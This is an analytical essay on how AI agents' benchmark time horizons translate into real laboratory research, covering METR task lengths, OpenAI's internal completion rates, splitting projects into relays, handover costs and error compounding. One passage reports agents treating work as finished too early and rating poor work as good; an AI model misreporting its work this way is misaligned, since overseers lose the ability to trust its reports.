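METR times people who have never seen the code they are working on. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, and says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need in a familiar job.

The overstatement can be large. On a small set of issues from METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain it. AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the staff's times would. So a model with a two-hour horizon based on contractors' times could complete about half of the jobs that METR's staff would finish in 7 to 24 minutes. The range based on staff times is the useful one for an employee deciding whether to delegate a task.

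The gap should shrink as tasks get longer, because an outsider spends much of the extra time learning how the project works and only has to learn most of it once. Suppose a contractor needs three hours for a fix that takes a maintainer 20 minutes. If the extra 2 hours 40 minutes all went on learning, and a 40-hour job required no more learning than that, the contractor would take only 7% longer than the maintainer on the 40-hour job. In real projects, a bigger job requires more learning, since it involves more of the code and depends on more past decisions. But for the ratio to stay at five or above, the learning would have to grow in full proportion to the job. For tasks of a month, a ratio nearer to 2 than to 18 seems likely, though nobody has measured it.

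SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software, provides some indirect support for this. Its task times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Horizons based on these estimates doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the estimates fall furthest below contractors' times on the easiest issues. If they are right, hard tasks are longer relative to easy ones in these estimates than in contractors' times, so a model moving from easy to hard tasks appears to advance faster. The horizon inside a company would then start far below the benchmark horizon and slowly catch up.

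Besides the difference in familiarity, Kwa expects top engineers, such as those at the leading AI companies, to be faster than the people METR hires, but he doesn't estimate how much faster.

### Vague goals and missing feedback

Laboratory work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited, and whether the environment changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones, so messiness seems to delay automation without blocking it. The comparison is inconclusive, because even the messier tasks had a clear goal and an automatic scorer, and much research has neither.

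Failed runs show that agents built on older models struggled when they had no feedback on their progress or had to look for information that the instructions didn't mention. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, gave up too early in half of 32 failures.

Automatic scoring can also overstate how much usable work a model produces. In August 2025, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a few months old, on real software issues. The model passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of them (±19 percentage points). Reviewers who read a subset of the submissions by hand found none that a project could accept without further work. This result of zero can't be turned into a factor for converting task lengths, because the model may not have succeeded half the time at any length under the stricter standard.

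Models have improved enormously since then, but they can still pass a test without being able to do the job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees. In one task in METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. These results concern quality and judgment as much as task length, so adjusting the time horizon is a rather crude way to account for them.

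In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that horizons on "randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies" are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and says this gap does not seem to be growing rapidly. On software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, he estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than on METR's suite, up from the factor of 4 he had once expected.

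Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests for such a task and work until its program passes them, so a mistake slows it down but doesn't ruin the result. This requires that the agent itself can check the work as it goes, not just that METR can check it. He thinks this matters more than the difference between tasks that only an evaluator can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

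That March, Cotra reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on METR's suite. Greenblatt's ratios would convert this to four to six hours on typical internal tasks and about 240 hours, or six work-weeks, on easily checked software, which is 40 to 60 times longer. He bases the ratio for internal tasks on his impression of how models perform and gives no data for it.

### People fail at long tasks too

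METR's method also understates models' abilities in one respect, because it counts only the times of people who finished a task. People succeeded in just 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks (51%). These failures are why the human horizon that Jurkovic used for his low end is only about 90 minutes.

METR thinks this figure is too low. Kwa explains in his note that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so METR did not treat their failures as evidence of difficulty. METR also asked them to work as quickly as possible, in code they had never seen. An employee who gets stuck can ask a colleague or try again tomorrow. People's horizons in their own jobs must be much longer than 90 minutes, or companies could not plan anything that takes a week.

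The failures' effect on models' horizons depends on why they happened. If every failure meant that the task was harder than its official length implies, models' horizons would rise by 28 to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler's calculation. Replacing METR's geometric mean of the successful times with the ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer. Both adjustments are much smaller than a factor of 5 to 18 for context.

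Human failure matters more when a company decides what success rate to demand, because the company should compare the AI with whoever would otherwise do the work. If its researchers complete 70% of their month-long projects, an AI that completes 50% is 20 points behind them, and a 98% requirement would hold the AI to a much higher standard than the staff meet. But a failure that goes unnoticed does more harm than one that somebody reports. Greenblatt found that agents tended to treat work as finished before trying serious improvements, and sometimes rated work as good when it wasn't. Such an agent may need a higher success rate than a careful colleague would.

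### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

All of these corrections start from a benchmark. OpenAI instead studied the work its own researchers give to coding agents, and published its latest estimates in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). The table shows the completion rates that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

| Estimated human time | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
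|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an earlier report with the same main title, describes the basic method, which the November comparison uses in updated form. The tasks are requests that researchers actually made, not a prepared test set, and nobody timed a person doing them. An AI classifier goes through the sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" covers anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

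These choices bias the rates in different directions. Dropping uncertain outcomes probably raises them, since agents do badly on work that is hard to judge. Counting only unaided completions lowers them, because a researcher's hint may rescue a task or may only save time on one the agent would have finished anyway. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. Including successes that involved some steering therefore more than doubles the success rate for tasks of that length.

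The increase since March is also an imperfect measure of progress because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The increase understates the gain in ability if researchers chose more ambitious tasks as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly.

With those reservations, the rates imply a rough horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the first band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the second is 5.7. In March the odds of success were 0.30 in the first band and 0.15 in the second, so doubling the task length halved the odds, which puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which puts it at about 2.2 hours. A two-parameter curve always fits two points exactly, so these data cannot test the fit, and the March horizon lies below the range of the bands. The growth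 is still plausible, because a rise from 50 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months is one doubling every five months, close to the recent pace on benchmarks.

Time horizons are much shorter on laboratory work than on benchmarks. Opus 4.6's benchmark horizon of 12 hours is 14 times as long as the 50 minutes in OpenAI's March figures, which date from about the same time. For October, the benchmark horizon could be anywhere from Claude Mythos Preview's 17.4 hours to the work-week reported for the newest models in November, which is 8 to 18 times as long as the laboratory figure of 2.2 hours. The comparison mixes different companies' models, and Kinniment and colleagues themselves describe the capabilities behind the newest horizons as "getting harder to measure". But the gap seems clearly larger than Greenblatt's factor of two or three, and not far from Lifland's 20.

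Most of the disagreement might arise because OpenAI and METR count different people's hours. OpenAI describes its unit only as the estimated time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code, and an outsider would need five times as long, then 2.2 hours at OpenAI is about 11 hours on METR's scale. The remaining gap would be a factor of 1.6 to 3.6, which is roughly what Greenblatt estimated. This explanation relies on a guess about the classifier and on a ratio that METR measured in its own repositories.

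The agents' success rates also vary widely between kinds of task, which an average doesn't show. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that the agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, this gap would correspond to a 20- to 40-fold difference in horizon. A company could hand over nearly all of its monitoring while its engineers still wrote most of the serving code, so a single internal horizon would not describe both kinds of work.

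It was not obvious beforehand that models would succeed less often at real work as tasks got longer. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model could do it. Kwa considers pay a decent proxy for hours and says he still doesn't know why the correlation was missing. In OpenAI's internal figures, success falls as tasks get longer, which is some reason to think a time horizon is meaningful for those tasks.

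The gap looks even wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared company data with horizons extrapolated from an index that combines many benchmarks. The extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios may be this large partly because success falls more gradually with task length at OpenAI than on METR's tasks. In the October figures the slope β is about 0.66, which makes the 80% horizon an eighth of the 50% horizon, or about 16 minutes. That is far shorter than the shortest task in OpenAI's bands, and it falls in the range from two to thirty minutes where Fithian found that extra human time adds almost no difficulty on METR's tasks. If the same is true at OpenAI, a small error in the success rate would change the 80% horizon by a large factor.

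Naam concludes that the benchmark charts dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research. The charts do mislead anyone who takes a month on the benchmark to mean a month of work at OpenAI. METR's numbers could still be right for METR's tasks, and forecasters could still use them if the ratio of benchmark hours to hours of real work held steady. Naam says that the gap is growing, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. At the 50% horizon, the gap did not clearly widen from March to October. Neither comparison is strong evidence about the trend, because researchers are changing what they delegate.

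### A benchmark month, converted

A simple conversion uses only the success rate and Greenblatt's ratio for internal tasks.

| What the horizon refers to | Divide by | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's kind of task, 50% success | | 167 hours |
| METR's kind of task, 80% success | 4 to 5 | 33 to 42 hours |
| Internal company tasks, 80% success | 2 to 3 | 11 to 21 hours |

An AI with a one-month horizon on the benchmark would succeed at 80% of internal tasks of 1.5 to 2.5 days. The second step assumes that Greenblatt's ratio, which he gave for 50% success, also holds at 80%. Naam's figures suggest that it doesn't, so the bottom row is more likely too high than too low.

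Dividing by the 5 to 18 for context as well would shrink the month too far, to between 37 minutes and about four hours. Random internal tasks already come with unfamiliar code, vague instructions and slow feedback, which are presumably why horizons on them are shorter. Taking off more for messiness after applying Greenblatt's ratio therefore counts the messiness twice. Dividing by the context factor also counts context twice, unless his ratio is in outsiders' hours, and he doesn't say whether it is. Even then, 5 to 18 would be too large, since the factor should shrink on tasks that take weeks.

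The corrections for success rate and messiness also overlap. A model falls short of 80% at a given length partly because some tasks of that length are messy. Among equally messy tasks, success might drop more sharply with length, and raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% would then shorten the tasks a model can handle by less than a factor of four or five. A ratio measured directly on a company's own tasks, at the success rate the company needs, is more useful than any product of separate corrections.

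Forecasters mostly need to convert the other way, from laboratory work to benchmark hours. Under the simple conversion, AI would need a 50% horizon of 8 to 15 months on METR's kind of task to do a month of internal work with 80% reliability. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, AI would get there 14 to 18 months after it reached one month on the benchmark. Replacing Greenblatt's two- or threefold gap with the 8- to 18-fold gap from OpenAI's October figures raises the required horizon to roughly three to seven and a half work-years and the delay to 22 to 29 months. Two forecasters can therefore agree that AI must handle a month of real research, yet one can set the benchmark threshold at months and the other at years.

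## Whether long research projects split into short pieces

Companies divide large projects among many employees and replace those who leave halfway through. If AI can work the same way, it only needs to handle tasks as long as the longest piece, which might take a week or two even when the project takes years. Thresholds of several work-years are based on the assumption that an AI must carry a long project from beginning to end.

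### From a failing test to a year's work

In March 2026 Cotra argued that longer tasks are easier to divide among people. Her shortest example is an hour spent debugging one failing test. Two people couldn't split that hour, with one adding a print statement and the other reading the error message, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day's work, such as writing a simple browser game, can be divided, but not well. A colleague could do the graphics, but whoever writes the game logic needs to know how the graphics work, and handling the player's input means changing the main loop. One person would probably finish sooner alone.

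A month's work can be split fairly well between people. One programmer can build the checkout pages of an online shop while another builds the inventory panel, and it helps if someone first writes down how the parts fit together. Projects of several work-years nearly always go to several people. Cotra suspects that most large software projects are "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". A possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough.

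Taken to the extreme, her argument implies that AI able to do 80-hour tasks consistently could make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager AIs would spend their working week dividing up the project, other AIs would do the pieces, and good records would mean that no one had to remember the whole project. A 50% horizon of 80 hours would not be enough, since a mistake in one piece can spoil the pieces that depend on it. The 80-hour figure is only an example, and a reader of Redwood Research's blog guessed that most tasks would break into eight-hour pieces.

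Cotra doubts that the extreme version will fully work. People on a project benefit from an intuitive understanding of the whole that their task lists don't record. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this understanding to carry it out might itself be a two-month task.

This objection could restore most of the original threshold. If planning takes a third as long as the project and can't be divided, the AI needs a horizon a third as long as the project. Lifland's 125 years would become 42. At 4.5 months per doubling, AI would reach a 42-year horizon only seven months before a 125-year one. If 80 hours were enough, AI would reach the threshold more than four years before it reached 125 years.

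Whether a long project can be split into short pieces therefore depends heavily on whether its planning can be split too. In companies it can to some extent, because an architect settles the main components and each component's team plans its own part. Suppose that at every level, planning takes a third as long as the work it divides. A project of 1,000 hours would need 333 hours of planning, 111 hours to divide up that planning, and 37 hours to divide up the 111. In total, planning would add about half to the labour, and no single planning job would need to take more than a week. But planning can't be divided this way where one decision affects every component, as the choice of a data format often does.

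Cotra is somewhat optimistic because agents are much cheaper and more patient than people. A company could have them do far more documentation and task-tracking than any human team would tolerate, and she thinks this might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

### Solo time and team time

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. His example is counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One reader might need ten hours, so the count ranks as harder than a nine-hour bug hunt when tasks are measured by solo time. But 300 people reading a page each could finish it in a minute or two.

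Kwa's rule that only serial labour counts already excludes this case. Team time extends the rule to projects that can be partly split up. According to Cotra, the two measures have given nearly the same results on METR's tasks so far, because METR designed those tasks to be hard to split up and few take longer than about 20 hours. The measures should diverge on longer tasks. Kwa writes in a note for METR that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, unlike METR's self-contained tasks.

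If team time is the better measure of difficulty, horizons in solo time should grow faster and faster. Suppose a large team needs 8 hours for a task that takes one person a day, 80 hours for a one-month task and 320 hours for a one-year task, and that AI's horizon in team time doubles every 4.5 months. Its horizon in solo time would then double every 3.4 months between a day and a month, and every 2.5 months between a month and a year. Solo-time growth would speed up even though the AI was improving at a constant pace, because a smaller share of the work in longer projects would have to happen in order.

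This reason to expect faster doublings differs from Lifland's, which concerned the skills that long tasks require. Cotra wrote that if Cunningham was right, the upward bend should begin "about now". Measurements above 16 hours have been too imprecise to show whether it did.

Team time would be hard to measure because METR would have to hire whole teams for months, and the result would depend on how good their managers were. But team time wouldn't fall to zero as the team grew. Communications of the ACM (2019), a computing magazine, describes a comparison of published studies and cost models. They differ on how much time extra spending can save, but in all of them every project has a shortest possible schedule.

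Cunningham's METR survey of ability metrics (July 2026) leaves out team time and compares agents with people mainly by money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. Measuring by money avoids having to specify how many people work at once. But counting the horses costs about the same with one reader or 300, so cost alone cannot distinguish a large, easily divided job from a hard one.

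### The decomposed horizon

A commenter on Greenblatt's post about massive software tasks suggested another way to measure divisible work. Greenblatt had estimated that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on easy-to-verify tasks that need few new ideas. The commenter replied that one person working for years is the wrong comparison if a company can spend freely on running agents. The alternative was to measure a project by T, the number of hours each person would have to work on it if the supply of people were unlimited.

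The commenter's main example was rewriting an existing program when the original and a set of tests are available. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, add the missing behaviour, and run the other tests to check that nothing broke. Someone with a few days could do this several times and then leave the project. Searching for security flaws can also be split among many people, since they can look in different places and follow up the most promising leads. The commenter thought the horizon on such projects might really be a few days or a week.

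If this account is right, the agents' code should also be hard to maintain and have many mistakes in the parts the tests didn't cover, as code written by a crowd of newcomers would. The commenter saw roughly this pattern in programs that agents had rewritten. This modestly supports the account, because one person who had spent a year on the code would probably have kept it more coherent.

Greenblatt broadly agreed and made the definition more exact. An AI has a decomposed horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each work for one week before someone new takes over. The team may use at most about 100 times the project's normal labour, because without some limit a big enough team could solve certain problems just by trying everything. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the models' horizon on these tasks was only a few days by this measure.

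An AI with a one-week decomposed horizon is more powerful than one with an ordinary one-week horizon, because it can do projects of any length that a succession of one-week workers could finish. Greenblatt wrote that it could speed up AI research a lot, whereas an ordinary one-week horizon at a 50% success rate would be "much less of a big deal". The commenter accepted that AI with short horizons could have large effects, and that perhaps even the AI of that time could, given broader training and much tedious adaptation. In that case, the commenter added, AI would still be weak at learning on the job, and people would stay closely involved for longer.

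Greenblatt also saw disadvantages in the new measure. Agents may become far better than people at working in short shifts, which would make a team of people working in shifts a poor standard of comparison. Predicting what a company could achieve with much more labour split into much smaller pieces is also hard, and he was pretty uncertain about this for the tasks that matter. He suggested that forecasters could instead keep the ordinary horizon and give a separate one for each kind of task.

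### What a handover costs

Each new worker has to find out what the previous ones did. Suppose a shift lasts T hours and the worker spends the first c hours learning the state of the project. That leaves T − c hours for progress. A project that needs W hours of progress then takes W/(T − c) shifts, and the total labour is

$$L = W\,\frac{T}{T-c}$$

If each new worker needs four hours to understand the project (c = 4), eight-hour shifts double the total labour, while 40-hour shifts add only 11%. Four-hour shifts achieve nothing, because each worker leaves just as they come to understand the project. A project of one work-year (2,000 hours) would take 500 eight-hour shifts or 56 shifts of 40 hours.

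| Time to learn the state (c) | 4-hour shifts | 8-hour shifts | 40-hour shifts | One-month shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.07 times the labour | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 hours | No progress | 2.0 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 40 hours | No progress | No progress | No progress | 1.31 |

Doubling the labour would be a serious problem for a company that employs people, but it might be acceptable for one that runs cheap agents. Shifts shorter than c, the time it takes to learn the project's state, are useless however cheap the agents are. Greenblatt's cap hardly changes this minimum. With c at four hours, the labour reaches 100 times the normal amount only when the shift is down to four hours and two and a half minutes. In this simple model, the decomposed horizon that a project requires is therefore barely longer than c.

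The model also assumes that c stays the same as the project grows. Suppose instead that each newcomer needs one hour of catching up for every 100 hours of progress already made. With 40-hour shifts, half of every shift goes on catching up once the project has reached 2,000 hours of progress. At 4,000 hours the whole shift does, and the project stops. If k is the catching-up time per hour of past progress (here 0.01), the largest possible project is

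$$W_{\max} = \frac{T}{k}$$

The labour required rises steeply before that limit. The first 2,000 hours of progress take about 2,800 hours of labour, but 3,600 hours of progress take more than 9,000. An AI with a fixed horizon can therefore handle projects of any size only if c stops growing at some point. Good design can stop that growth by letting a newcomer work on one part without understanding the others. Code that is hard to maintain raises c for everyone who comes later, so the faults the commenter noticed in agents' programs could eventually stop a long relay.

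### How much an agent has to relearn

T is the amount of work, in human hours, that an agent can do before it becomes unreliable, and c is the share of T that it uses to recover the state of the project. A person might take a day to read 300 pages of notes, while an agent can read them in minutes with little risk of going wrong. Greenblatt thinks AIs are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in a complicated state if someone has written it down reasonably clearly.

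Short pieces may suit agents better than long ones. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) points out that language models reason less well as their context (the text they have in view at once) grows. A long task fills the context with commands, outputs and earlier reasoning. Splitting the task into self-contained parts, each done by a separate agent with its own context, spares any one agent from working with all that text. People usually get better at a project the longer they spend on it, so short shifts may hurt their work more than they would hurt an AI's.

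How much an agent has to relearn also depends on what the previous agent leaves behind. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) had coding agents work on 75 software issues that would take people between 15 minutes and four hours, and interrupted them at 181 points, such as just after the first change to the code or the first test result. A second agent then took over the same files with no explanation, with notes, or with a full log of what the first agent had done.

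When the same small open model, Qwen, was used for both agents, the second agent's run had a median of 99 events (actions and their results) with only the files, 53 with a written summary, and 41 with the full log. More than half of the work in the files-only runs therefore seems to have gone into rediscovering what the first agent had found. The summary or log raised the share of solved issues by less, from 46% to between 51% and 53%. The best commercial models would presumably work out the state of the task more easily.

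An unexplained handover added the most work when the first agent had already seen a test fail and begun to respond. The files showed the latest change but not the reason for it, and the median rose to 122 events. People often fail to record this kind of knowledge. A research team may know that a certain test gives noisy results, or that an obvious idea has already failed, but never write it down.

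Keeping the full log solves the problem only for short tasks. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the prompt with the log already had a median length of 87,000 characters, compared with about 10,000 for the prompt with a summary. The log of a year's work would be far too long to read every time a new worker takes over, so somebody has to choose what to keep without knowing which details a later worker will need. An AI company can also save an earlier agent's context, restart that agent months later and ask it questions, an option human teams usually lack.

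Working at the same time creates other problems, because no agent can wait for the others to finish. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents that each wrote part of a program scored 25 to 39 percentage points lower than one agent that wrote all of it. More detailed instructions did not close the gap. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents adding two features to the same software succeeded less often than a single agent adding both, and letting the pairs exchange messages didn't help.

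Both experiments date from early 2026, and newer models may coordinate better. But the difficulty goes beyond poor communication. In *When Agents Coordinate* (August 2026), eight agents each did one step of a calculation, and every run failed over a rounding convention that affected two neighbouring steps. The agents discussed the convention every time but never settled it, because it belonged to neither agent's step. Shared files helped on work that required many messages, where they cut the agents' output by about 42%. A manager could have fixed the rounding problem in one sentence, but would have had to look at both steps together to notice it.

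### People in relays and teams

Ought, a research nonprofit, had programmers take turns at difficult puzzles, each working for ten minutes before passing the work and some notes to the next person. A typical puzzle asks for the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged into exactly four other cubes. Some participants spent their turns tidying the notes and writing out clear next steps for the others. Some of the problems seemed impossible to solve in ten-minute turns. One person involved later said that little could be concluded about the larger scientific question, citing complications that included the make-up of the teams and the software. Even a clear failure would have been weak evidence about AI with a horizon of a week, because just understanding such a puzzle can easily take ten minutes.

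Firmer numbers come from *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, in which Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers build parts of a small online-shopping service in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone in the usual way. The others worked in groups of seven on tiny tasks, such as adding one behaviour to one function, and each task came with a description of everything the developer needed to know.

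Developers in the groups finished their first contribution after 44 minutes on average, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. A group of seven got 5.76 times as much done as one developer, and each member was 1.3 times less productive than someone working alone. Reviewers who didn't know which method had produced the code found no significant difference in its quality. So dividing the work into very small pieces took only about 30% more labour.

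But the experiment left out the work of dividing up the project. Somebody had to design the service, define its functions and write the descriptions, which Cotra expects to take a lot of effort. The program was also small and new. In their review of earlier research, Aghayi and LaToza report that developers who join an established project have only shallow knowledge of it after four months and may need three years to become fluent. They also report that people stay at companies such as Amazon and Google for about two years on average. Projects at these companies therefore also pass from person to person, though over years, and they keep going partly because newcomers can ask colleagues who are still there.

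The classic warning about larger teams comes from Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s. His law states that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project, often from the people who are busiest with it, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. If every member of a team of n people must coordinate with every other, the number of pairs is

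$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

A team of five has 10 pairs of people who might need to coordinate, and a team of fifty has 1,225. Fifty people who work one after another need only 49 handovers. Brooks's argument is therefore a stronger objection to dividing work among agents that run at the same time than to dividing it among agents that run one after another.

Data from real projects mostly support Brooks. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) describes a study of 58 large open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers, in which output per developer fell strongly as teams grew. One likely cause is that developers in larger teams more often have to change other people's code. Other researchers found in similar data that larger teams were more productive per person. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues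 examined this disagreement using many more projects and again found that productivity fell with team size. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their main analysis with four software tools, and the result held with each.

These are correlations, and they depend on who counts as a member of the team. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) notes that the study of 58 projects counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, although a small core may write up to 90% of a project's code. A popular project with hundreds of one-time contributors would show low output per person even if its core team lost no time to coordination. Large teams probably waste labour, but the evidence does not reliably show how much.

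### One laboratory project, piece by piece

The data-ordering project from the first section shows how these demands on time might combine. Suppose the company spends 1,000 hours, or six work-months, on the project. The hours in the table are invented and exclude time spent waiting for computers.

| Step | Hours for one researcher | Several agents at once? | Agents in 40-hour shifts? |
|---|---|---|---|
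| Decide what to compare and how large a gain would matter | 40 | No | One shift is enough |
| Score the documents by difficulty and sort them | 160 | Yes | Yes |
| Change the training code to read documents in order | 120 | Partly | Yes, with good tests |
| Set up and watch 60 small training runs | 240 | Yes | Yes |
| Find out why the gain disappears in larger models | 160 | Hardly | Only with a careful log |
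| Run the evaluations and check them for errors | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| Judge the results and recommend what to do | 80 | No | Badly |
| Add the method to the company's main code | 80 | Partly | Yes |

Just over half of the labour (520 hours) divides easily among agents working at the same time. A larger share can be done by agents working one after another, because some steps that can't be split can still be handed over. For example, two agents changing the training code at once would get in each other's way, but one can continue where another stopped if the tests show what already works.

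The search for the missing gain is the hardest step to classify as splittable or not. The cause might be the sorting, a fault that appears when the training run restarts, or a setting that suits only small models. Separate agents could check each suspicion, but every result changes which check is worth doing next. If agents instead work in a relay, the total time depends on how well the log lets each new agent catch up. If catching up takes four hours, the 160 hours of work take 178. If nobody recorded the failed attempts and catching up takes 20 hours, the work takes 320.

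Judging the results takes only 80 hours, but it is hard to split up because the same mind has to weigh all of the evidence. It also takes research taste, so being able to handle longer tasks wouldn't necessarily make an AI better at it.

This project requires a six-month horizon if the horizon has to cover the total labour. If it only has to cover the longest piece, the project requires two weeks when a relay of agents can handle the search for the missing gain, and about a month when one agent has to do the search alone. If horizons double every 4.5 months, AI would reach the shorter horizons 12 to 16 months before the six-month one.

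That estimate assumes that someone could have written the table in advance. In a real project, nobody would have planned the fifth step, because nobody knew the gain would disappear until the small runs had finished. Most software teams have a rough idea of what they are building, so they can divide much of the work at the start. A research team has to divide its work again after every surprise, and whoever does so needs to remember why the team ran the earlier experiments. This may take only a few hours a week, but it continues for the whole project. It seems to be the hardest part of research to do without a long horizon or a very good set of notes.

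How well research can be divided also affects how much faster it would go once AI could do all of it. A company could run thousands of agents, but they would add little if most steps had to wait for earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* distinguishes a soft limit of this kind, which would slow the acceleration, from a hard limit, which would prevent a runaway acceleration. In the data-ordering project, extra agents could finish the 60 small runs sooner if the company had enough chips, but they would have to wait for the results before interpreting them.

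## How errors build up when pieces are chained

Splitting a project into twenty short pieces makes each one easier, but the whole project may still fail if an agent gets one piece wrong and nobody notices. Whether an AI with a short horizon can finish a long project therefore depends heavily on how reliably errors are caught and fixed.

### A constant chance of failure

The simplest account comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes of human work. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of H completes a task of length t with probability

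$$P = 0.5^{\,t/H}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Suppose a company has a project of 160 hours, about a work-month, and splits it into twenty 8-hour pieces that all have to be right. An agent completes each piece with probability 0.5^(8/H), so it completes all twenty with probability

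$$\left(0.5^{\,8/H}\right)^{20} = 0.5^{\,160/H}$$

This equals the agent's chance of completing one 160-hour task. In this model, splitting the task into pieces, however small, does not by itself improve that chance. The agent needs a 160-hour horizon for a 50% chance of success, whether or not the task is split.

### What a check adds

Now suppose that something checks each piece, such as a set of tests, and that the agent starts the piece again whenever the check finds a fault. Each attempt is sound with probability p, and the check catches a faulty attempt with probability d. An attempt can be sound, with probability p, or faulty but accepted, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Otherwise the check catches the fault, and the agent tries again with the same odds. Only accepted attempts end the process, so an accepted piece is sound with probability

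$$s = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose an agent has a horizon of about 25 hours and completes 80% of 8-hour pieces. Without checks, it gets all twenty pieces of a project right 1% of the time. If a check catches 90% of faulty pieces and the agent redoes them, the chance that an accepted piece is correct, s, rises to 0.976, and the whole project succeeds 61% of the time. If the check catches 99%, the project succeeds 95% of the time. The agent needs only about 1.2 attempts per piece on average.

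With a check that catches 90% of errors, AI needs a horizon of 18 hours instead of 160 for an even chance of completing the project. If the horizon doubles every 4.5 months, AI would reach 18 hours about 14 months before it reached 160.

Most of this gain comes from checking rather than splitting. If the company left the project whole and applied a 90% check only at the end, the agent would need a 46-hour horizon for an even chance of success. But it would attempt the entire project 5.5 times on average, which would take 880 hours of work. Splitting the project and checking every piece reduces this to about 210 hours, because the agent redoes only the pieces that fail. A piece is presumably also easier to check than a month's work all at once.

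Checks can also reject sound pieces. If the check rejected a tenth of them, the project's chance of success would fall only from 61% to 58%, because the main effect of a wrong rejection is another attempt.

These figures assume that failures are random, with the same probability throughout a task and on every retry. They also assume that each error lies inside a piece, where a check can find it. Real agents deviate from all of these assumptions to some degree.

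### Whether the failure rate stays constant

Ord's curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. It implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and METR had measured a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. The curve fitted people less well. Their 50% horizon was about 90 minutes, so a constant failure rate implies that they would succeed less than 1% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

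Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data in which the failure rate can rise or fall. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

$$P = 0.5^{\,(t/H)^k}$$

This is Ord's model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the failure rate seems to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. The Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve each fitted seven of the models better, so neither was better overall. Hamilton's result still persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026.

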